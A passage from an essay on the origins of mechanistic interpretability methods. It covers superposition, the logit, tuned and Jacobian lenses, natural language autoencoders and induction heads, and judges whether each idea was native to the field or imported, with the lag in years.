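The toy model has the same form, with $Wx$ as the measurements, and the first version of the paper already cites compressed sensing as a reason to find superposition plausible. But the experiment doesn't seem to be built from that theory. The toy model recovers the signal with a single layer, rather than by solving an optimisation problem as compressed sensing normally does. It expresses sparsity as the probability that each entry is non-zero, instead of counting the non-zero entries. It learns its matrix and may ignore some features, whereas compressed sensing requires a matrix with certain properties. It also assigns each feature an importance, which the phase diagram depends on and which has no counterpart in compressed sensing.

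The paper's credits support this reading. Olah suggested the toy model, and two other team members clarified the connection to compressed sensing. The team also thanks Piotr Indyk, who had helped prove a version of the bound, and Alex Dimakis for discussing the results and advising how they might connect to their fields. The team probably asked for this advice after it had results, as people usually do.

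The bound itself is an import. In an appendix, the team turns the toy model into a compressed sensing algorithm, so that Indyk's lower bound applies to it. The proof assumes that the network reconstructs its inputs accurately and that its matrix roughly preserves the lengths of sparse vectors. If each feature is active with probability $p = 1 - S$, then $k$ is about $pn$, and the number of features per dimension can be at most

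$$\frac{n}{m} \le \frac{C}{p \log(1/p)}$$

for some constant $C$. With $C = 1$, purely for illustration, the limit is about 4 features per dimension at $p = 0.1$, 22 at $p = 0.01$ and 145 at $p = 0.001$. This told the team something the experiments could not, that at a fixed sparsity the number of features can grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions.

Sparse coding, an older idea from outside the field, may have shaped the experiment itself. The first version of the paper cites Olshausen and Field's 1997 work on sparse coding to justify making the features sparse, and without sparsity the network would not have shown superposition. But the same passage also cites the team's own experience with networks and the fact that most parts of an image don't contain a dog's head, so the team would probably have made the features sparse anyway.

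### Local and distributed codes

Neuroscientists have long asked whether the brain gives each thing its own neuron (a local code) or represents it by a pattern over many neurons (a distributed code). In 1989 Simon Thorpe illustrated the options with four shapes in four colours. A local code needs 16 neurons, one for each coloured shape. Eight are enough if four stand for colours and four for shapes. Four are enough if each coloured shape has its own pattern of on and off neurons, since four neurons have $2^4 = 16$ such patterns.

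Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, argues that Thorpe's codes, usually placed on a single scale from local to distributed, differ in two ways. The eight-neuron code uses composition, building each object from independent features, while the four-neuron code uses superposition, assigning whole objects to arbitrary patterns. The two strategies compete for the same patterns. If $n$ features can occur in any combination, they need $2^n$ patterns, and $m$ neurons have only $2^m$, so $n$ can't exceed $m$. If only one item occurs at a time, the same neurons can represent $2^m$ items. Four neurons can therefore represent 4 features that combine freely or 16 that never occur together. When features rarely combine, most patterns go unused, and superposition can fill them. Olah describes this as an informal version of a key result in compressed sensing.

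He doesn't claim the distinction is new, thinks it quite possible that someone in neuroscience or connectionism had already drawn it, and asks readers for references. The detailed comparison came after the experiment. He explains that people often asked how superposition related to distributed representations, and that the team had thought about it more since publishing.

The team knew the older contrast by the time they wrote the first version, which cites Thorpe and borrows his example of shapes and colours. They use the example to compare their results with neuroscience, not to design the network. They also report that the neuroscience they had read didn't treat the chance of features occurring together as central, whereas their experiment depends on it. Convergent reinvention is therefore the best label for this part, but some doubt remains because distributed representations were so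 familiar in connectionism by 1986 that they may have influenced the team without anyone looking them up.

### Labels and lags

| Part of the work | Label | Source date | First use | Raw lag | Adjusted lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy network, phase diagram, geometry | Native | None | 2022 | None | None |
| Features in superposition | Convergent reinvention, or near import through Goh | 2016 (Arora) | 2020 (*Zoom In*) | 4 years | 4 years |
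| Recovery bound | Import | 2006 | 2022 | 16 years | 16 years |
| Local and distributed codes | Convergent reinvention | 1989 | 2022 | 33 years | 33 years |

The advance as a whole is mixed, but its core is native. The adjusted lags in the last two rows are long because small networks with a hidden layer have been common since 1986. Both would be five years if counted from the transformer. The bound's raw lag would also fall, to 12 years, if counted from the 2010 proof that the appendix uses. It would be 12 years as well if the first use were dated to 2018, when Arora and other colleagues used compressed sensing to show that sums of word vectors preserve most of the information about which words a text contains. The four years in the second row are not strictly an import lag, because Arora's team was already interpreting a learned representation in 2016.

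Researchers could have trained a network with 20 inputs in the 1990s, but they had little reason to until polysemantic neurons became a problem. Uptake was quick. People at Redwood, DeepMind and OpenAI had reproduced parts of the work before "Toy Models of Superposition" appeared, and Redwood published its own version the next month.

### What later theory added

Much of the theory that followed treats the toy model as a problem in compressed sensing. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, calls compressed sensing superposition's "nearest classical analogue". *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) applies frame theory, the study of sets with more vectors than dimensions, to the toy model's formula. Readers had already told Anthropic's team that frame theorists call the triangle the Mercedes-Benz frame.

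Ivanitskiy and colleagues use colours to illustrate why sparsity is needed. In their example, red, green and blue point to the corners of a triangle. The three directions add up to zero, so adding equal amounts of all three doesn't change the vector. A dark red of (1/3, 0, 0) therefore gets the same vector as a salmon pink of (1, 2/3, 2/3), and no method can tell them apart afterwards. If at most two of the three colours can be present, each vector corresponds to only one set of amounts.

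They then ask when the formula correctly identifies which features are active, ignoring how strongly. With $d$ neurons and well-spread directions, it succeeds for every set of up to roughly $\sqrt d$ active features. If the active features are random and occasional failures are acceptable, the limit rises to roughly $d/\log n$. For $d = 10{,}000$ neurons and $n = 1{,}000{,}000$ features, these limits are 100 and about 700 active features, ignoring constants.

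Other papers study how many dimensions a purely linear readout needs. Garg and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, prove that the number of dimensions must grow almost as $k^2$ if one fixed linear map has to read every combination of $k$ active features to within a set tolerance. In compressed sensing, it only has to grow in proportion to $k$. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, lowers the linear readout's requirement to about $k \log n$ by requiring only that the readout work with high probability for a given set of active features.

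Garg and colleagues also conclude that adding a bias and a non-linear function to the readout barely increases the number of features a model can store. Their result differs from the two-feature example, in which superposition depended on the ReLU, because the two use different standards for a successful readout. Suppose a feature is active 1% of the time, giving it a variance of 0.0099, and a readout is off by 0.1 on every input. The readout's squared error is 0.01, which is larger than the variance, so by that measure it is useless. Yet checking whether the readout is above 0.5 would always show whether the feature was active. The toy model's loss penalises small errors on the many inactive features. If later layers of a real network can ignore such errors, superposition in that network depends less on the ReLU than it does in the toy model.

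Shi and colleagues review other ways in which the toy model is too simple. Its main experiments use independent features, though Elhage and colleagues also tried correlated ones and found that networks tend to keep them perpendicular or, failing that, side by side. Prieto and colleagues showed in 2026 that correlated features can help reconstruct one another, and that training then arranges them in clusters and rings like those found in language models. In 2024 Victor Lecomte and colleagues found that random starting weights can tie several features to the same neuron even in networks with room for every feature, so a polysemantic neuron is not proof of superposition.

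Micah Adler and Nir Shavit proved in 2024 that, for certain families of logical tasks, computing features takes far more neurons than storing them, although the toy model makes the two requirements look nearly equal. A layer with $m$ neurons can store a number of yes-or-no features that grows exponentially with $m$, but a network of that width can compute only about $m^2/\log m$ new ones.

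## The logit lens, an idea with no clear outside source

The logit lens takes the last step of a language model, which turns the residual stream into a prediction, and applies it partway through the model. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist described the method in *interpreting GPT*, posted on LessWrong in August 2020, and wrote that he had not seen the observation made elsewhere. Engineers who wanted faster networks had already come close to the idea, so it could be either native or a near import.

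### Reading a prediction halfway

After layer $\ell$, the lens computes

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\, W_U\big).$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after that layer, LayerNorm is the rescaling the model performs just before its output, and $W_U$ is the model's own unembedding matrix. The lens needs no training. It skips the later layers, so it gives the prediction the model would make if those layers added nothing to the residual stream.

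The post applied this to the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48 layers, with the abstract of the paper that introduced GPT-3 as input. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early prediction was "oreceptor", and later layers converged on the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", an early prediction was "million" and the final one was a comma, although the abstract has "billion". The earliest layers often gave nonsense or a word of roughly the right type, and by the middle layers the final prediction was usually among the top candidates.

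As nostalgebraist pointed out, a network could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same thing, but the lens would then show gibberish. He suggested two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. Its layers add to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so the easiest thing for a layer to do is leave the vector unchanged. Training also usually penalises the squares of the weights, which favours many small changes over one big one. A single change of size 4 adds 16 to the penalty, while four changes of size 1 add only 4 in total.

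The state after the first layer already looked more like the final prediction than like the input token, which surprised him because he had expected a gradual shift from one to the other across the layers. Two readers objected that his measure of similarity, the KL divergence, isn't a true distance, and suggested measuring from the input as well. That showed a much smaller jump. The input token seldom stayed the top prediction, but it often ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of 50,257 tokens, so the model hadn't discarded it.

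Repetition was a harder puzzle. He gave the model the sentence "Sometimes, when people say plasma, they mean a state of matter", followed by "Other times, when people say". The model correctly predicted "plasma", but the word rose to the top only in the last few layers, even though the repetition is obvious from the text. The readers' plots offered a clue, because the first "plasma" stayed unusually visible in the layers above it. He guessed that early layers preserve rare words so that later positions can copy them, but admitted that this didn't explain why "G" and "PT" faded in the other example. The lens reads one position at a time, so it can't show a word that is stored elsewhere until an attention head has moved it. (Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, later provided a mechanism.)

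### Early exits and iterative refinement

People took predictions from the middle of a network before the logit lens existed. An early-exit network saves time by making its predictions for easy inputs before the last layer. *BranchyNet* (2017), first presented in 2016, describes an image classifier with side branches that each make a prediction. The network stops processing an input at a branch if the prediction there has low entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread. With four classes, the entropy is about 0.17 for probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, and 1.39 for four equal probabilities.

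Transformers soon had intermediate predictions too. *Character-Level Language Modeling with Deeper Self-Attention* (2018) made every layer of a deep transformer predict the next character, but only to aid training. It phased out these extra predictions over the first half of training and didn't use the extra output layers afterwards.

A translation model came closest to the formula. Elbayad, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Depth-Adaptive Transformer*, attached an output classifier to each of six decoder blocks and computed $\mathrm{softmax}(W_n h_n)$ at block $n$. In their English-French model, all six blocks shared one output matrix, which makes this almost identical to the logit lens. On a smaller German-English task, where each block had its own matrix, predictions from the first block scored 34.1 BLEU and those from the sixth scored 36.2.

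However, Elbayad and colleagues trained every block to predict the next word, so their early-exit research didn't test whether blocks could do this without such training. The 2020 post showed that a model trained only on its final output also has readable predictions in its middle blocks.

Research on residual networks, whose layers add to their input as a transformer's do, came closer to the discovery. In *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) asked why deleting or reordering layers in such networks does little harm. They proposed that a group of layers produces a rough estimate of a representation and then refines it. In a 50-layer image classifier, the average difference between a block's values and the final values of its group was close to zero in three of the four groups, and the spread of the differences shrank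 from block to block. They compared vectors but didn't turn them into predictions.

The strongest precedent is *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (2017), by Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues. They took a 110-layer image classifier and applied its final classifier after each of the last five blocks, which is the logit lens for images. They looked at borderline cases, where a probability shift of less than 10% would change whether the answer was right. Overall accuracy barely changed over these blocks, but the next block corrected a good share of the borderline cases. Like nostalgebraist, they wanted to understand the network rather than speed it up.

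### Native or near import

The logit lens is better labeled native, because the post explains how its author could have reached the idea without any of this work. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors into tokens, and he describes this matrix as a "dictionary" that works at any point. The vectors at both ends made sense when translated, so he asked whether the ones in between did too. *VISIT* (2023), a later study that used the lens, gives the same account of the idea's origin.

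The lens is also simple enough that different people could easily think of it independently, so its likeness to early exit is weak evidence of borrowing. In December 2020, Mor Geva and colleagues applied the output embedding to the residual stream at each layer of a 16-layer language model and found that about a third of its final predictions had emerged in the bottom few layers. If they hadn't seen the post, they came up with the same idea independently within four months of it.

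The best evidence for a near import is that nostalgebraist compared his results to *Universal Transformers* (2018), which describes a model that revises the vector at each position by applying the same layer repeatedly. That model can also vary the number of revisions, so it is related to early exit. But he cited the paper for the view that a transformer refines a guess, as an interpretation of his results, and the post doesn't suggest that the paper gave him the method.

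The verdict would change if a draft, an old comment or his own recollection showed that he had read about early exits, or the 2017 paper, and applied what he had read to GPT-2. Later credits can't settle the question. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book-length text, says the post introduced the lens, but Nanda's guide was just as definite about activation patching and was wrong. The 2017 paper alone doesn't make the lens an import either, because it was itself an attempt to explain what happens inside a network. If it counts as interpretability, the idea is still native and its first use moves back three years.

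| If the source was | Label | Source date | Raw lag to 2020 | Adjusted lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outside work (most likely) | Native | None | None | None |
| Early exit in image classifiers | Near import | 2016 | 4 years | 3 years |
| Final classifier applied to earlier blocks | Near import | 2017 | 3 years | 3 years |
| Shared output matrix in a transformer | Near import | 2019 | 1 year | 1 year |

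The adjusted lags start from the transformer's introduction in 2017. The delay was short under any of these labels. OpenAI had released the full-size GPT-2 only nine months before the post.

The post then took about a year to enter the literature. The earliest known paper to cite it is *Ecco* (Alammar, 2021), which presented a software library for inspecting language models at a conference in August 2021. The library shows how a word's rank changes from layer to layer. In a small GPT-2 model given "The keys to the cabinet", only the last of six layers ranked "are" above "is". If Geva's team counts as an independent user, three groups had used the lens by 2021 and the uptake delay was one year. If only people who demonstrably knew of the post count, the delay was two years.

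### The tuned lens

How well the lens worked turned out to depend on the model. In May 2021, nostalgebraist extended the post to other models and offered a modified lens, because the original didn't work well on some of them. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) documented that the plain lens gave poor predictions for BLOOM, GPT-Neo and a small OPT model. In BLOOM and OPT, its top guess was often the input token in more than half the layers. The most striking result in 2020 had seemed to be that GPT-2 moves quickly away from its input, but this was evidently not true of transformers in general.

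Even where the lens gave sensible words, it was biased. Suppose a model's later layers always add 3 to the score of "the". The lens leaves out those layers, so it underrates "the" in every text. To measure such errors, Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's predictions over many texts and compared them with the model's averaged output. In most layers of a GPT-Neo model, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the outputs of a small and a large model from another family, Pythia, differed by only 0.0068 bits.

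The tuned lens corrects for this with a matrix and a constant for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(h_\ell A_\ell + b_\ell).$$

The constant $b_\ell$ approximates what the later layers add on average, and the matrix $A_\ell$ converts the vector to the last layer's coordinates. Training adjusts both to match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. This is a kind of trained probe, but it keeps the model's own unembedding. For the largest GPT-2, $A_\ell$ has about 2.6 million entries, while a newly trained output matrix would have about 80 million.

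The new lens had much less bias and predicted the next token better in every model family tested. It also seemed to rely on information that the model uses. In one layer of a Pythia model, the researchers deleted directions from the activations one at a time, and the effects on the lens and on the model's output had a rank correlation of 0.89. They also tried using the lens to detect prompt injections, which are hidden instructions meant to hijack a model, and it was perfect or nearly perfect on five of nine tasks. A simpler detector that used the raw activations of a middle layer did at least as well on eight of the nine.

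Unlike the original post, this paper ties the lens to older work. Belrose and colleagues call the logit lens an "early exiting" technique and take the idea of iterative inference from the 2017 paper on image classifiers. They also repeat one of that paper's experiments on a transformer and find that, at every layer, at least 95% of the updates pointed in a direction that would lower the model's loss, though only slightly. The tuned lens is therefore a mixed case, combining a native method with a theory that took six years to arrive from research on image networks. Early-exit engineers arrived at a similar correction in *DEED* (2023), published some months later, which describes a translation-style model with a linear layer that adapts early vectors before they reach a shared output.

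Researchers still use the plain lens even though a replacement exists, partly because they don't always want a better match to the final output. *VISIT* uses it because its researchers were interested in the model's interim guesses. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) uses it on models that reason in vectors instead of words, to find out when the correct intermediate result of a calculation becomes readable. Users have become more careful, however. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, restricts the lens to the last ten layers because early readings can be unreliable. A clear reading also doesn't prove that the model uses the word. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10.

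### The Jacobian lens

In 2026 Anthropic's researchers produced a version that measures causes. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ask what would happen to the model's output if one changed an activation slightly. For each layer they compute

$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} ,$$

the effect of a small change at position $t$ on the final layer at the same position or any later one $t'$, averaged over positions and a thousand texts. They multiply the activation by this matrix before the usual normalisation and unembedding. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, the result is the logit lens.

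The Jacobian lens differs most clearly from the tuned lens when a model reasons silently. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models, gives the example of asking how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The model has to identify a spider before it can answer "eight". Training a lens to match the final output rewards it for showing "eight" as early as possible, and Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead in this way. The Jacobian lens picks out words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later, so it can show "spider". In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence about a painting while working out $3^2 - 2$ in its head, as instructed. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones.

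The J-space is the set of activations formed by adding positive amounts of a few of these word directions, typically no more than 25. To find the J-space part of an activation, the researchers use a search algorithm for sparse approximation. This is the old problem of sparse coding, with a dictionary drawn from the model's vocabulary. The researchers split the vectors for various concepts into the part inside the J-space, about 6 to 7% of the variance, and the rest. Then they asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and swapped its choice for another. Swapping only the J-space part brought the new answer into the model's top five in 59% of trials, while swapping the much larger remainder did so in 5%.

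The team compares the J-space to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists think makes information available to many parts of the brain at once. The comparison is an import because it supplied the properties the team tested for. As with the 2018 study of selective neurons, neuroscience provided questions more than a method, since the Jacobian lens refines the logit lens, which interpretability researchers already had. The team reports that the plain logit lens reveals much of the same structure, but less reliably in early layers. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* judges the Jacobian lens useful mainly for generating hypotheses and expects many false positives.

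### From single words to sentences

All these lenses describe an activation with a list of tokens. Patchscopes, which Google researchers introduced in 2024, lets the model describe it in a phrase instead. The user inserts the activation into a separate prompt and reads the model's continuation. Google's PAIR research group suggests using this to debug wrong answers or find harmful information that a model holds but doesn't express. *The Elephant in the Question* (2026) extends the approach to models that also make images. The researchers rescale the activation for a word such as "animal", insert it in place of "thing" in the request "a photo of a thing", and look at the resulting picture.

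Natural language autoencoders learn to write the description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$, and the other turns the text back into an activation. Training minimises the average of

$$\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert^2 ,$$

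where AR is the copy that reconstructs the activation. A good description must therefore contain enough information to recover the original vector. The trained systems account for 60 to 80% of the variance. Nothing in this formula requires readable text, so the researchers first train both copies on ordinary summaries and then penalise the writer for drifting too far.

They tested the descriptions by having Claude Opus 4.6 write a line to rhyme with one ending in "grab it". The description at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the description to one about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's state. The model then often ended its line with "mouse" or "house", though this kind of steering worked only about half the time. The descriptions also contain false details. For example, the description for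 a text about a dynasty might mention a king who doesn't appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims are more likely to be true if they recur at neighbouring tokens.

The system has the same aim as the logit lens, but it uses standard machine learning methods, autoencoders and reinforcement learning. It is also a recent case of independent discovery. While the Anthropic team was working on it, another researcher, Chalnev, built a closely related pair of models with the same kind of training. The team learned of this only while preparing its paper.

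## Induction heads and the analysis of transformer circuits

In the "plasma" example, the model had to copy a word from its first appearance, which induction heads can do. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the score of the token that followed it, so that after A B … A the model predicts B. Anthropic researchers reported these heads in December 2021, in a tiny transformer. The discovery is one of the clearest native advances in the field, although engineers had built much the same rule into other networks years before.

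### Two heads in sequence

Suppose the model's tokenizer splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", and the name appears twice in a text. After reading the second "D", the model should predict "urs".

At the first "urs", a previous-token head in the first layer attends one position back and writes into the residual stream that the preceding token was "D". At the second "D", a head in the second layer attends to the position with that record, which is the first "urs", and raises the score of "urs" as the next token.

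A standard head can't do this alone because its attention score depends only on the vectors at the two positions it compares. Before any head has acted, the vector at "urs" contains no information about the previous token, so induction heads need at least two layers.

### Multiplying out the paths

Elhage and colleagues worked this out on transformers with one or two layers and no feed-forward layers. In the one-layer case, the scores for the token after position $i$ are

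$$x_i W_U + \sum_{\text{heads}} \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O W_U ,$$

where $x_j$ is the embedding of the token at position $j$. Multiplying $W_V W_O W_U$ by every embedding gives a table of how attending to any token changes the score of every possible next token. This is the head's output-value circuit.

The attention weights $a_{ij}$ come from applying softmax to the scores $x_i W_Q W_K^{\top} x_j^{\top}$, where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's query and key matrices. Computing these scores for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary gives a second table, the query-key circuit, which shows how strongly each token attends to every other token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one table has about 2.5 billion entries, too many for anyone to read, but the largest entries usually made sense. Most of the heads turned out to copy tokens.

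The tables also explained some odd mistakes. A head that helps with "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" attends from "in" or "at" back to "keep". Its contribution to the prediction then depends only on "keep", so it raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay" in both places. As a result, the model gives slightly too much probability to "keep … in bay".

For two layers, write $H_1$ and $H_2$ for everything the heads in each layer do, with the attention weights held fixed. The whole model is then a product that expands into a sum of paths:

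$$(1 + H_2)(1 + H_1) = 1 + H_1 + H_2 + H_2 H_1 .$$

The last term covers information that one head moves and a later head moves again. Elhage and colleagues removed the terms in turn and found that this one contributed little, so the second layer's extra power had to come from where its heads attend.

By the second layer, the vector at position $j$ is no longer just $x_j$. It is $x_j + p_j$, where $p_j$ is what the previous-token head wrote there about the token at $j-1$. The score for attending from $i$ to $j$ therefore contains the term

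$$x_i W_Q W_K^{\top} p_j^{\top} ,$$

which compares the current token with the token before $j$. If a match scores 8 and each of 99 other positions scores 0 (made-up numbers), softmax gives the match about 97% of the attention. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the first head's output enters through the second head's key.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" found that one first-layer head, which attends to the previous token, fed strongly into a few second-layer heads. These second-layer heads, called induction heads, look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. They still found the right places in repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowledge of English is no help. The weights also fit this account. By a summary measure based on eigenvalues, every induction head's query-key table matched tokens with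 themselves, and its output-value table copied tokens to themselves. A software bug had distorted the paper's diagram of which heads feed into which. The corrected version kept the previous-token head but showed that two of the induction heads also use a head that looks several tokens back.

### The jump early in training

In-context learning is a model's ability to predict better by using earlier text in the same prompt, without changing its weights. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, argued that induction heads might account for most of it in transformers of every size. They measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token.

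They followed 34 models through training, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. In models with more than one layer, the difference jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means that correct tokens get about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early on, since $e^{0.4} \approx 1.5$. Induction heads formed in the same window. The change left a visible bump in the overall training curve, although that curve averages over so many tokens that most new abilities don't show up in it.

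Two things that appear together may have a common cause, so the team also intervened. They changed the architecture so that each position's key could mix in the key of the position before:

$$k'_j = s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1} ,$$

with $s$ between 0 and 1 and learned in training. This does the previous-token head's job and makes induction possible in a single layer. One-layer models now had the jump too, and two-layer models had it earlier. The team also removed heads one at a time from the small models. In those without feed-forward layers, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads.

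The evidence was much weaker for large models, as Olsson and colleagues stressed. They had no ablations for the series that included the 13-billion-parameter model, and only 14 or 15 snapshots of each model in it. They rated their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal in small attention-only models, but only medium and correlational in large ones. They also suggested that large models have room for other combinations of heads, which could form at the same time and matter more.

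Their most suggestive evidence from the large models was a handful of examples. One head copied random sequences, as an induction head should, and also attended to the right words when the model translated between English, French and German. Another found earlier lines with the same pattern as the current one, and put about 65% of its attention in the right places. Such heads might complete A B … A with something that only resembles B.

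In early tests, the simple description of the mechanism accounted for most, but not all, of what an induction head does. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported that, in his group's two-layer models, replacing the previous-token head with an idealised one that always attended exactly one position back recovered 99% of the loss that removing the head would cause. Replacing the induction head's attention with a simple matching rule recovered about 65%, and letting the rule match two tokens instead of one added another 10%.

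### What later studies corrected

Olsson found that after the jump, a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model had about the same in-context learning score. This should have caused more worry than it did, because large models are far better at picking up a task from examples, so the measure was evidently missing something.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. Adding that output to another prompt can make a model do the task without useful examples. In 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters, removing function-vector heads damaged few-shot learning (doing a task from a few examples) more than removing induction heads did. Some heads are partly both, so Yin and Steinhardt also removed induction heads while sparing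 the strongest function-vector heads. In models above a billion parameters, this hurt few-shot learning about as little as removing random heads did. Olsson's measure, by contrast, depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads in all but the smaller models.

A training experiment supports this. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained a billion-parameter model without counting its errors on tokens that an induction head could predict, which made up 31.7% of the text. The sudden jump disappeared. Accuracy at repeating random sequences fell by 66%, and only one head scored above 80% on the standard induction test, compared with 12 of 128 in an ordinary model. But on 34 tasks that require the model to produce its own answer, such as naming a country's capital, the modified model averaged 19.5%, against 20.6% for the ordinary one. When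 none of the examples in the prompt contained the right answer, the modified model scored 22.1% and the ordinary one 15.1%. Ignoring the same number of tokens at random left copying intact, at least over the 5,000 steps tested. The main comparison rests on one pair of training runs, though extra runs and a larger model showed similar trends.

Evidence from small models, however, supports the original hypothesis. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, found the training examples that contributed most to induction heads, many of them repetitive LaTeX or XML. Removing these examples delayed the heads' formation and repeating them sped it up, and in-context learning changed correspondingly. Chen and colleagues call this direct causal evidence for the hypothesis. But their retrained models had at most 160 million parameters, and Yin and Steinhardt also found that the two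 kinds of heads mattered about equally in their smallest model. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, mixed snippets of copied random text into the training of models with up to a billion parameters. This increased induction activity but didn't reliably improve few-shot performance.

The idea that one head does both literal and looser copying also needs revision. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that separate heads copy whole words by meaning and handle word-level translation. When they removed the literal-copying heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) concludes that Llama-3.1-8B combines induction-style copying with a representation of the underlying structure in a graph-learning task.

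The mechanism that Elhage and colleagues described is well established, but the claim that it explains most in-context learning in large models now looks wrong if in-context learning means learning tasks from examples. A count of advances should therefore credit the discovery of a copying circuit, not a general explanation of in-context learning.

### Earlier machines that copied

Engineers were building copying into networks long before anyone looked for it inside a transformer. Pointer networks, which Oriol Vinyals and colleagues introduced in 2015, use attention to pick an item from the input as the output. In 2016 Edouard Grave and colleagues gave language models a cache that stored each past state of the network with the word that came next. When the network reached a similar state again, the cache raised the probability of that word. The cache follows the induction rule, but matches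 the network's state instead of the last token.

The closest match is older still, from 2014, when Alex Graves and colleagues at DeepMind tested their Neural Turing Machine, a network with a separate memory, on a task called associative recall. The network saw a series of items, then one of them again, and had to produce the item that had followed it. It learned to look up the repeated item's location in memory and move to the next one. Olsson and colleagues report signs that GPT-2 has a version of this, a second kind of induction circuit in which the first head finds the earlier copy of the current token and fetches its position, and the second head attends to the position after it.

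Olah, whom Elhage and colleagues credit with discovering induction heads, certainly knew about Neural Turing Machines. In 2016 he and Shan Carter published an illustrated guide to attention that explained them, including the lookup and the shift. This shows that he knew the method, but not that he used it to find induction heads. The main circuit in the 2021 paper also works differently, because the previous-token head labels every position in advance and nothing has to shift afterwards. Someone looking for the Neural Turing Machine's method would have looked for a circuit that shifts after the lookup.

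The more basic reason to call induction heads native is that the Anthropic researchers found them in an ordinary transformer, which had learned to build a lookup out of two heads without being designed to. Graves's and Grave's teams had built lookup mechanisms into their networks. Knowing that the rule is useful might lead someone to look for it, but it wouldn't reveal that the rule was there or how it worked. Built-in and learned lookups can still substitute for each other. In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), models with a built-in copying head copied better than ordinary models but had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in the ordinary ones.

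### Catalogues, paths and the word "circuit"

Earlier studies of attention had described half of the circuit. In 2019 Olga Kovaleva and colleagues sorted the attention patterns in BERT into five types. One was a diagonal stripe, which heads produce by attending to a neighbouring token, as a previous-token head does. Another was a vertical stripe, which heads produce by attending to the same special token from every position. An induction head that finds no match attends to the first token, so on text without repetition it would also produce a vertical stripe and seem to do nothing. Cataloguing heads one at a time gave researchers no reason to ask whether a diagonal head was producing information that another head used, so the catalogues didn't include the idea of composition.

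The mathematics is less original. The most striking precedent that Elhage and colleagues name is a paper by Yihe Dong and colleagues, who had derived the same expansion into paths earlier in 2021 to study what attention can compute. Elhage and colleagues don't say whether they had read it first, so the expansion is either a near import or an independent reinvention.

The circuits approach, which started with image models, is best classed as native, with a borrowed analogy. Its vocabulary sounds like neuroscience, and neuroscientists had explained cells by their wiring for decades. In 1962 Hubel and Wiesel proposed that simple cells respond to edges because each gets input from a row of cells that respond to spots. Circuits research explains a car detector in the same way, as built from wheel and window detectors. *Zoom In* drew on cell biology instead. It compared the study of circuits to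 the arrival of the microscope and modelled its three main claims on Theodor Schwann's claims about cells. These analogies gave researchers the ambition to look closely at small parts and expect them to make sense, but not a procedure for reading weights. The transformer work had to replace much of the procedure for image models anyway, and Olsson and colleagues call their own ablations only "loosely similar" to knocking out a gene.

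### The likeness to human memory

When people study a list of words and then recall them in any order, they tend to go from one word to the word that came next on the list. Psychologists explain this with the contextual maintenance and retrieval model, published by Sean Polyn and colleagues in 2009. It assumes that each word gets linked to a slowly changing mental context:

$$t_i = \rho\, t_{i-1} + \beta\, t_i^{\text{IN}} .$$

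Here $t_i$ is the context after word $i$, $t_i^{\text{IN}}$ is what that word adds to the context, and $\beta$ sets how fast the context changes. Recalling a word brings back the context in which it appeared, and that context cues the next word.

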